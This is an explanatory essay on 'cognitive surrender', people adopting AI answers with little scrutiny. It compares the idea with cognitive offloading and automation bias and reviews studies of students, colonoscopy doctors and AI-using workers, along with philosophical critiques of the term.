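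Suppose three students get the same word problem about two trains. One pastes it into a chatbot and copies the answer. Another sets up the equation and asks the chatbot to solve it, which is offloading, as when Ana set up the equation for the bat and the ball. The third asks for a worked solution and reads every line. All three finish sooner than they would have alone, but none of them can use a chatbot in a testing center. The second student kept thinking about the problem, but she practiced less algebra and may do worse on a supervised test. Offloading also weakened people's memory in the laboratory, so a loss of learning can occur without surrender.

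The 27% figure is an average, and very different habits could produce it. Every student might have saved about a quarter of their time by handing over the calculations. Or students might have pasted in only some of the problems and spent a tenth of the usual time on those. The share of problems they would have had to paste in is

(0.0284 × 11) / ln 10 ≈ 0.14,

or about one in seven. The first habit looks like offloading and the second like surrender. Researchers could tell them apart better by checking whether a cluster of very short attempts appeared after 2022, but the paper analyzes averages.

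The researchers' one argument for surrender in particular is that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made people faster without a comparable loss of learning, because students still did the reasoning. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements for those older tools.

Some students do copy. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, Sina Rismanchian (who also worked on the mathematics paper) and colleagues judged that a fifth relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course. But adopting an answer as one's own can mean either handing it in or believing it, and a student who pastes in a chatbot's answer to finish homework may have no opinion about whether it is right. People in the Wharton experiments had to say how confident they were, which is at least some evidence of what they believed.

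### Doctors working without their AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether experienced doctors get worse at something they already do well, whereas many of the mathematics students were learning something for the first time. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the system was automatically switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

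The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterward, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

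The study was observational, with no comparison group of centers that went without AI, and the centers' workload also rose. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Chance may also have exaggerated the decline, because the two centers with the highest initial rates fell the most, and more ordinary results tend to follow an unusually good three months.

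The results on days with AI raise another doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, more than on days without AI but less than before the AI arrived, though the drop from the earlier rate could be due to chance. A review of 20 randomized trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. If the Polish doctors had lost only some of their unaided ability, one might expect them to do better with AI than they had originally done without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials overstated the benefit because using AI had already made doctors worse at the unaided colonoscopies in the comparison. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also explain the result by lowering detection on both kinds of day.

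A later trial in Norway found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI.

| Percentage of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
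| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. In the last phase, the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI completely. Osmani similarly asked whether doctors with decades of experience could really lose a skill in three months or had only changed their habits. But the Norwegian trial ran for more than three years, and the less experienced doctors may have improved enough to hide a loss. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

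### Surrender and loss of skill

Cognitive surrender happens while people are using AI, whereas a loss of skill appears afterward, when they work without it and do worse than they once did. Surrender, offloading and automation bias can each reduce practice, so any of them could lead to that loss.

Three doctors might all find fewer adenomas without AI after three months of using it, and their detection rates wouldn't show how each had relied on it. One might decide to let the AI search for growths while she concentrates on steering the camera and judging whatever it marks, which would be cognitive offloading. Another might take an unmarked screen as a sign that the bowel is clear and gradually stop looking, which is how automation bias leads to omission errors. A third might accept the AI's verdict on every patient without forming his own, which would be cognitive surrender.

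Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence at Brunel University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain that the Polish study highlights the fear of automation bias. But the AI was off during the colonoscopies that showed the decline, so the doctors could not have been following its alerts or taking a lack of alerts to mean there was nothing to find. They may have shown automation bias when the AI was on, but the researchers did not count the growths that both the doctors and the AI missed.

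Budzyń and colleagues assume that doctors came to rely too much on the AI and became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI during colonoscopies. Eye movements are a more direct sign of scrutiny than detection rates, but a doctor who deliberately left the search to the AI would also move her eyes less.

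People can also surrender without losing a skill. Ana won't forget how to divide because a chatbot split one bill for her, and if she had never learned, she would have no skill to lose. Careful checking doesn't always preserve a skill either. A programmer who reviews every line of an AI's code gets practice in reviewing code but little in writing it.

### What workers say about checking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three real tasks they had used AI for and said whether they had thought critically while using it. People reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59%.

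Participants reported critical thinking less often when they were confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with half the odds of reporting it. For someone with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking, one more point would mean a chance of about 43%. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in doing the task oneself, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output. General trust in AI made no difference once the researchers accounted for these more specific judgments.

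The survey can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. The same people rated both their confidence and their mental effort from memory, and they may have felt more confident in AI on tasks that needed less thought.

Their reasons for not thinking critically were often sensible. Of the 319 workers, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial, and 11 said that checking wasn't their job. A person who used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns, for example, had colleagues who verified and rewrote the text. Other reasons were more worrying. Lack of time was a reason for 44 workers, including a sales representative who risked losing the job by missing a daily quota, and 58 described obstacles to inspecting the AI's answer, such as not knowing enough about the subject.

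A "yes" to the question about critical thinking doesn't prove that the person scrutinized the AI's reply either. Lee and colleagues counted setting a goal and refining a prompt as critical thinking, so someone could write a careful prompt, paste in the reply unread, and truthfully say yes. The researchers also note that a person who uses an AI's text unchanged may have judged it critically and found nothing to change.

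The workers mostly said that thinking took less effort with AI. They said so in 79% of the ratings for organizing and summarizing ideas, but only 55% of those for evaluating them. In about 16% of cases, evaluation took more effort with AI, presumably because they had to check the AI's answer. The researchers give four possible meanings of "less effort". People may have thought just as much with the AI's support, offloaded some of the thinking, thought less overall, or confused the effort of thinking critically with the effort of the whole task. Only thinking less overall would suggest surrender, and the ratings don't distinguish it from the other possibilities.

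Surveys also miss what people don't notice or won't admit. In Rismanchian and colleagues' study of undergraduates, more than half of those who showed clear patterns of AI use denied using it. Workers whose employers allow AI have less reason to deny using it, but they may still prefer to describe themselves as careful.

### Students who could not follow their own code

Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, compared students' answers to different kinds of question. The 43 students, at the University of Victoria, spent a semester building a web application in teams and were encouraged to use AI. They filled in three surveys with both closed and open questions. Members of eight teams also discussed their work in four 90-minute focus groups, with two teams in each.

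In the closed questions, almost all the students said that AI had saved time or helped their team reach its goals. The only sign of a problem was that 15 students after the first phase, and 14 after the second, disagreed that AI had helped them learn software architecture (the overall design of a program).

The open answers and the focus groups gave a different impression. One student wrote that AI was very helpful but that they still didn't understand what the team was doing. When the moderator asked what people did with information they couldn't check, one student said they would try to keep going and another said "Cross your fingers". Four others nodded. A student who was stuck and short of time checked one AI model's answer by asking another model, which gave much the same reply.

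Students repeatedly denied letting AI make architectural decisions, but one had asked it which files the server side of the program needed and what to put in them, which largely determines the architecture. Cassee and colleagues think such students may not have recognized that they were making an important decision. Other students knew they had stopped following the code, so these accounts suggest that unawareness is common in cognitive surrender but not required for it.

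The researchers conclude that surveys like theirs are not suited to detecting surrender. That is true of their closed questions, which covered time saved, learning, team goals, the work of correcting AI, and its influence on design. None asked whether students had accepted code they couldn't explain. In the Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon survey, workers answered a yes-or-no question about critical thinking, and reported none in about 40% of their examples. A better closed question might therefore have revealed more, although students who mistakenly thought they had made the decisions themselves would still have answered it wrongly.

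The focus groups also show how reliance can build up over weeks. Twenty of the 43 students had no web development experience. Some had AI write code they couldn't judge, ran into errors they couldn't understand, and then asked AI to fix them. The result resembles the loss of understanding that Storey, one of the researchers, calls cognitive debt. Several students felt ashamed or said the work no longer seemed like theirs. One recalled that the team trusted the AI because nobody felt they knew more than it did. Lange would partly agree, since he recommends deferring by default to a reliable AI, but these students had little way of telling where it was reliable.

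How much people use AI is a poor measure of cognitive surrender, because other students used it heavily and still kept their judgment. One, who had already worked with the same programming tools, reviewed everything the AI wrote. Another still relied on it heavily in the second phase, but kept each conversation to one problem and supplied only the information needed for that problem.

These accounts come from students' memories, and students may speak differently in front of their teammates. The researchers left out teams with serious conflicts. They themselves interpreted the discussions as surrender, without raising the idea with the students. They say they can't count how many students surrendered, and that such a large, open-ended project may have overwhelmed beginners even without AI.

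### Comparison with the experiments

| In the experiments | Outside the laboratory |
|---|---|
| People who trusted AI more tended to follow its wrong answers more | Workers who were more confident in AI for a task reported less critical thinking |
| A 30-second limit did not increase use of the chatbot | Workers and students cited lack of time as a reason for not checking |
| Access to a chatbot raised confidence | Most students found AI useful, but some came to doubt their own knowledge |
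| Pay and feedback led people to reject more wrong answers | One student team used AI more cautiously after its software failed |
| Wrong advice left people less accurate than having no AI | No equivalent, because no study compared people given wrong advice with people given none |

The disagreement about time probably comes from differences between the tasks. Someone with thirty seconds to answer has little time to consult a chatbot, but a deadline makes AI more attractive when the alternative is a week of programming.

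The difference in confidence may be partly due to wording. Shaw and Nave asked people how sure they were of their answers, and someone can be surer of an answer because it came from a chatbot, yet feel less able to find it alone. The students had also spent months discovering what they couldn't fix, while most of the Wharton participants never learned which answers were wrong.

The student team in the table accepted whatever the AI produced until the team's software failed just before the first deadline. All the members then spent three hours watching tutorials on their programming framework, and concluded that the AI was not good at using it. This resembles the effect of feedback in the experiments, but the course had also relaxed its deadlines and taught a session on working with AI, so the failure may not have been the only reason the team changed its behavior.

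The mathematics and colonoscopy records don't show whether people scrutinised an AI's answers, because the researchers never observed anyone accepting or rejecting one. The survey and the focus groups do cover scrutiny, but only as people remembered it. We therefore have no everyday figure to compare with the first Wharton study, in which people followed 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers after consulting it. To estimate one, researchers would need to see people's conversations with AI, know which replies were wrong, and record what people did next. Software companies may be best placed to do this, since their systems can store an AI's suggestion, the programmer's changes to it, and any fault that appears later.

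## How the three concepts compare, and whether a new term was needed

Cognitive offloading, automation bias and cognitive surrender overlap, but they differ in what a person hands over and in how researchers detect them.

| | Cognitive offloading | Automation bias | Cognitive surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person hand over? | A task or part of one, such as arithmetic or remembering | Looking for information and checking it | Working out the answer and judging whether it is right |
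| Does the person still judge the result? | Yes in Shaw and Nave's narrow sense, but not necessarily in Risko and Gilbert's broad one | Too little, or not firmly enough to reject bad advice | Hardly or not at all |
| Must the aid be wrong for it to show? | No | Yes in most experiments, because researchers count errors | No by definition, but yes under the Wharton scoring rule |
| Must the person be aware of it? | No, although people often choose to offload | No | No, and Nave has described it as unnoticed |
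| How do researchers usually measure it? | How often people use an aid, sometimes compared with the best choice | Omission and commission errors | How often people adopt a chatbot's wrong answer after asking for it |

Suppose Ana wants her deposit back from a landlord in Lisbon. She decides what to argue, writes the letter in English, has a chatbot translate it, and uses the Portuguese she knows to compare the two versions. This is cognitive offloading, because the argument is her own and she checks the result.

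Suppose a woman's calendar app normally warns her when two appointments overlap. One day it gives no warning, so she accepts a three o'clock dentist's appointment without checking her calendar, which already has a meeting at that time. This is an omission error, a form of automation bias. It is hardly cognitive surrender, because the app gave her no answer to adopt.

Later Ana asks a chatbot whether she can get a refund on a train ticket. It tells her she can, and she cancels the trip, although the ticket's conditions, open in another tab, rule out refunds. This is both a commission error, because she acted on wrong automated advice that she could easily have checked, and surrender, because she adopted the answer with minimal scrutiny.

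If the ticket had been refundable, a researcher would have no error to count, but Ana would have thought just as little and would still have surrendered by Shaw and Nave's definition.

### Why Shaw and Nave wanted a new term

Shaw and Nave's central argument for a term other than automation bias is that people also accept correct answers without examining them. They write that people surrender to AI's outputs "whether correct or flawed", and they treat both the gain from good advice and the loss from bad advice as part of the signature of surrender. The gain is weak evidence, since people who check good advice carefully also benefit from it. But it is reasonable to count unexamined correct answers as surrender, because whether Ana thinks about an answer does not depend on whether the chatbot is right.

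Shaw and Nave argue against using the term "offloading" because people who offload a task still control their own reasoning. Nave told Knowledge at Wharton that people used earlier technology, such as calculators and GPS, to take over certain tasks, whereas AI can replace "thinking itself". Their paper is less consistent about navigation. Just before introducing surrender, they mention following Google Maps as one of the habits that led them to the idea, but they later give navigating by GPS as an example of offloading. Both could be right, because the distinction depends on how someone uses a tool.

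Shaw gave another reason to Wharton Executive Education. A human expert knows one field, is not always available, and hedges or admits ignorance, which prompts the listener to weigh the advice. AI answers questions on any subject at any time and, in his words, "carries few markers of doubt". Search engines also covered every subject at any hour, but for most of their history they returned a list of pages, and users had to choose among them and put together an answer themselves, which a chatbot now does for them. The Wharton experiments did not vary the AI's confident tone, so how much it matters is less clear.

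Shaw also said that control shifts from the person to System 3, and that this distinction "didn't have a name before this paper". Related names did exist, including "epistemic outsourcing", from a 2016 book by Michael Lynch, which Shaw and Nave cite as one of the ideas they extend. They added an explicit contrast with offloading and an experiment for measuring surrender. A name can help researchers study a behavior even if the behavior is old. Nave told Knowledge at Wharton that he wanted to define such tendencies so that researchers could study them, and that the experiment would let them test ways of changing how much people surrender.

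### Pritchard's argument about earlier tools

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard also argues that generative AI differs from earlier tools, in a 2026 article titled "Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will". Agentic AI can carry out multi-step tasks on its own. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, people who use an ordinary tool hand over a narrow task but keep the executive part of thinking, whereas generative AI makes a qualitatively different pattern possible.

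For example, if Ana uses a spreadsheet to budget for a holiday, she has to decide which costs to include and notice that the hotel charges per person. The spreadsheet only adds up what she enters. If she instead asks a chatbot to plan a week in Lisbon for $1,500, it decides what to include and when the plan is good enough. An agent that also books the flights could take over the decision to go ahead.

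This supports Shaw and Nave's view that AI lets people hand over more than a calculation. But the distinction is based on which part of the work a person gives up, while "minimal scrutiny" concerns how carefully they check the result. If Ana has the chatbot write the whole plan and then checks every price and opening time, she has given up most of the executive work without surrendering.

Pritchard's argument is philosophical, so it does not show how often people use AI in this way. It is also not entirely independent of the mathematics study that cites it, because he and Sina Rismanchian, one of that study's lead authors, worked together on the earlier study of 70 undergraduates. Generative AI may also differ much less from earlier human helpers than from earlier tools, from which it may differ greatly. For example, a travel agent could plan Ana's holiday, although a spreadsheet could not.

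### Deferring to a confident doctor

In June 2026, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues based their main objection on that comparison. They argue that cognitive surrender is simply epistemic deference, which philosophers have long studied and which means adopting someone else's judgment as one's own. A patient does this when she accepts a diagnosis without understanding the reasoning, and a manager does it when he accepts a colleague's plan because the colleague sounds confident and time is short. They say that if AI differs from the doctor only in scale, speed or availability, the difference is one of degree, and psychologists do not need a new cognitive system to explain it. All four critics helped write the 2024 article on a rival theory, System 0, so they are not neutral.

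Shaw and Nave had anticipated a narrower version of this objection, arguing that the feedback in Study 3 should have weakened any deference based on the chatbot's apparent accuracy. But some participants may have had good reason to keep trusting it, and the argument doesn't cover deference that has little to do with accuracy, as when a loyal patient keeps trusting her doctor after several wrong diagnoses.

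Shaw's point that human experts hedge is another reply, but this too could be a difference in degree, since some chatbots also hedge and some doctors never do.

A better reply, which Shaw and Nave do not make, is that people can defer carefully. A patient might choose a surgeon based on the surgeon's record, ask about the risks and get a second opinion, then accept a diagnosis that she can't evaluate herself. Surrender would then be deference in which the person examines neither the answer nor the source. This reply preserves the distinction, but it also means that surrender isn't unique to AI, because a patient can surrender to a doctor in the same sense.

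A difference in degree can still justify a new name. People trusted confident colleagues too much long before autopilots existed, but psychologists still found it useful to have a separate term for trusting machines too much. The deference objection is therefore stronger against adding System 3 to the theory of the mind than against using "surrender" to describe a behavior. Experiments comparing AI with human advisers have not settled how much the source matters, partly because the AI and the humans usually gave different advice.

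### AI that nobody consults

The same critics object that Tri-System Theory is built around consultation, in which a person asks a chatbot a question and receives an answer. They think this is becoming less typical because AI increasingly selects and arranges information before anyone asks for advice, and that a theory of consultation misses this influence.

They prefer System 0, which Massimo Chiriatti first proposed in 2021 and developed with colleagues. System 0 is AI that shapes what a person thinks about before fast or slow thinking begins. For example, Google's AI Overviews summarize a topic at the top of the search results, which settles what seems relevant before the user opens a page. A more speculative example is a watch that notifies its wearer that she is tired before she has considered how she feels. The zero also reflects the view that AI shapes thinking without understanding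 anything itself.

An AI system counts as System 0 to the degree that someone uses it habitually, trusts it and receives results tailored to them. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues argue that such a system becomes part of the person's mind, much as Clark and Chalmers said a notebook could. But companies design AI systems, unlike notebooks, to serve aims such as keeping users engaged. The critics use the term "cognitive colonization" for cases where those outside aims shape a person's thinking from within and the person takes the resulting judgments as their own. They acknowledge that the idea is still theoretical and that nobody has isolated the effect in an experiment.

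Shaw and Nave's theory is broader than the critics suggest. Their autopilot route and their diagram of the three systems allow AI to act before a person has begun to think, and their examples include a dating app's suggested match. Their paper also allows for users who don't notice they are deferring, although the critics say Shaw and Nave predict that people will be aware of it.

The objection applies better to the experiments, in which people always had to open the chatbot and ask. One later experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues partly addresses this limitation. The AI's answer appeared unrequested beside every question, and people still gave up many answers that would have been right. Surrender can therefore occur without people consulting the AI, at least when they can see an answer to adopt.

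The idea is harder to extend to what AI leaves out. If a search summary omits the cheapest hotel, Ana can examine every hotel it lists without ever considering that one. She has scrutinized the results, so "surrender" seems the wrong word. But the AI has still affected her choice, and System 0 describes this case better.

The critics' strongest evidence for System 0 is a 2023 experiment by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute. People made simulated medical diagnoses with a biased AI, then repeated its bias when they later worked without it. The critics argue that surrender cannot explain this, because surrender ends when the consultation does. But Shaw and Nave's hybrid routes include lasting changes in intuition. A lasting effect also doesn't show that the AI had become part of anyone's mind, since students can repeat a teacher's mistake for years.

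### Surrendering to a part of oneself

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also think the name "System 3" makes the theory self-defeating, because people surrender to something outside themselves. If AI is a system of the mind alongside intuition and deliberation, accepting its answer is like accepting one's own conclusion, not surrendering. If AI is outside the mind, it does not belong in the same series as Systems 1 and 2.

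Shaw and Nave already answer the first half of the objection in their paper. They place System 3 "outside the self" and write that only its consequences become internal, when people build its outputs into their thinking. On that view, surrendering to it is not a contradiction. The second half of the objection remains, because the number three suggests another part of the mind. Nave strengthened that impression when he told Knowledge at Wharton that they had added artificial cognition "as a third module".

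Shaw and Nave could make two further replies, though they make neither. First, they could drop the number and keep everything they claim about surrender, which requires only that a person adopts an outside answer without examining it. Second, they could argue that the critics' own theory suggests a person can, in a sense, surrender to part of the mind. To explain how AI could be part of someone's mind and still threaten that person, the critics point out that System 1 already contains biases that people would reject on reflection. They say AI differs because it joined an existing mind, much as a naturalized citizen is a full citizen who arrived by another route. But if part of a mind can work against its owner, it makes sense to speak of giving in to that part, as people do when they follow a gut feeling they know they should question.

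### Whether automation bias already covers it

The overlap with automation bias is a more serious problem for the new term. Shaw and Nave's contrast depends on treating automation bias as a matter of specific errors, but the original definition also included letting the machine replace one's own checking. Some recent definitions put even less weight on particular errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines the bias as a person's tendency to rely too much on an automated system, and treats errors and accidents as possible results. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) includes reduced independent verification in the bias, along with giving the machine's advice too much weight and inheriting its errors.

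By these definitions, Ana could show automation bias whenever she doesn't check the ticket's conditions, even if the chatbot is right. The older idea of complacency also covers that case. This makes it hard to dismiss Shimabukuro's complaint that Shaw and Nave never derive a prediction that doesn't also follow from automation bias.

Shaw and Nave reply that surrender is a broader disposition and that people who surrender stop deliberating. The lack of deliberation distinguishes surrender from strong automation bias, in which people consider contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway, but not from weak automation bias, in which they never look for such evidence.

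A more convincing reply starts from Shaw and Nave's remark that surrender is not inherently irrational, though they don't use it for this purpose. A bias is a fault, and Kahn and colleagues include that judgment in their definition when they refer to relying too much. "Surrender" describes how little a person thought and leaves open whether they should have thought more. Suppose a chatbot has answered 99 of Ana's last 100 questions about tickets correctly, and a mistake would cost her a few dollars. If she accepts its next answer without examining it, she is surrendering but not relying on it too much.

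Automation bias and cognitive surrender also cover different situations. Research on automation bias began with people who monitored a system as their job and had gauges or records that could expose its mistakes. By the strict test that Jovchevski and colleagues use, a case counts as automation bias only if such evidence was available. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job has no such evidence to check, and there may be no plainly wrong answer, but they can still adopt the chatbot's view without thinking about it.

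Other researchers have drawn nearly the same distinction under a different name. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), a long-term study of people who use computing systems to manage diabetes, describes "cognitive disengagement", in which patients keep using a system but do less to interpret, verify and question its outputs. The study separates this from automation bias because disengagement "need not involve an error" and can occur even when the system is reliable and patients rely on it appropriately. It also treats disengagement as more than extra offloading. This suggests that the older terms left something out, although it doesn't show that "surrender" is the best word.

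A new term was therefore useful mainly for cases where people accept an answer without examining it and the answer may well be right. However, the Wharton scoring rule counts surrender only when the chatbot is wrong, so the experiments provide more direct evidence about the cases that automation bias already covered than about those that justify a new term.

### How later papers use the term

Most researchers who have adopted the term keep its central idea, that AI's answer takes the place of a person's own judgment. *PAUSE* repeats the phrase about minimal scrutiny and adds that "agency itself transfers". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses "surrender" for cases where AI output replaces the user's judgment instead of supporting it. It lists surrender among the risks of treating AI as human-like, and argues that fluent language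 can lead people to respond to a chatbot as they would to a friend or a trusted expert. If that is why people surrender, the comparison with deferring to a doctor becomes more apt.

Researchers agree less about what kind of thing surrender is. Shaw and Nave count it in single answers, whereas *Faster Completion, Less Learning* applies the word to a trend among students whose use of AI nobody observed. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase of their paper, *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, for what they call a systemic risk. They argue that generative AI has turned "benign cognitive offloading" into this surrender because companies design AI products to be as effortless as possible. In their view, such products exploit people's reluctance to think hard and cause "severe automation bias". This account makes the three concepts parts of one process, whereas Shaw and Nave carefully separate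 them.

Researchers also disagree about whether people are aware of surrendering. Storey allows that surrender can be intentional. The software students interviewed by Cassee and colleagues described it as a feeling of emotional disconnect from their work. Cassee and colleagues suggest using the students' words to write questionnaires that could detect surrender early. Such a questionnaire might work well for people who feel uneasy about relying on AI, but it would miss anyone who surrenders without noticing.

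Later writers also tend to treat surrender as a fault. Storey calls offloading "a rational productivity choice" and warns that people who surrender may lose their critical engagement. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that teaching people how AI fails might guard against surrender. The word usually implies defeat, which encourages this reading. If researchers come to use the term only for relying on AI too much, it will lose its clearest difference from automation bias.

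Researchers also still use the older vocabulary. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), who include Evan Risko, who co-developed the 2016 offloading framework, write about "offloading to AI" when they discuss its long-term effects. They think the fear of losing particular skills is well grounded, but are less sure that AI will erode basic cognitive abilities, because those abilities seem hard to change. Cognitive training, for example, mostly improves performance on the task people practiced. For questions about skill, the amount of practice people lose may matter more than whether they surrendered or offloaded, so the broader term "offloading" may be enough.
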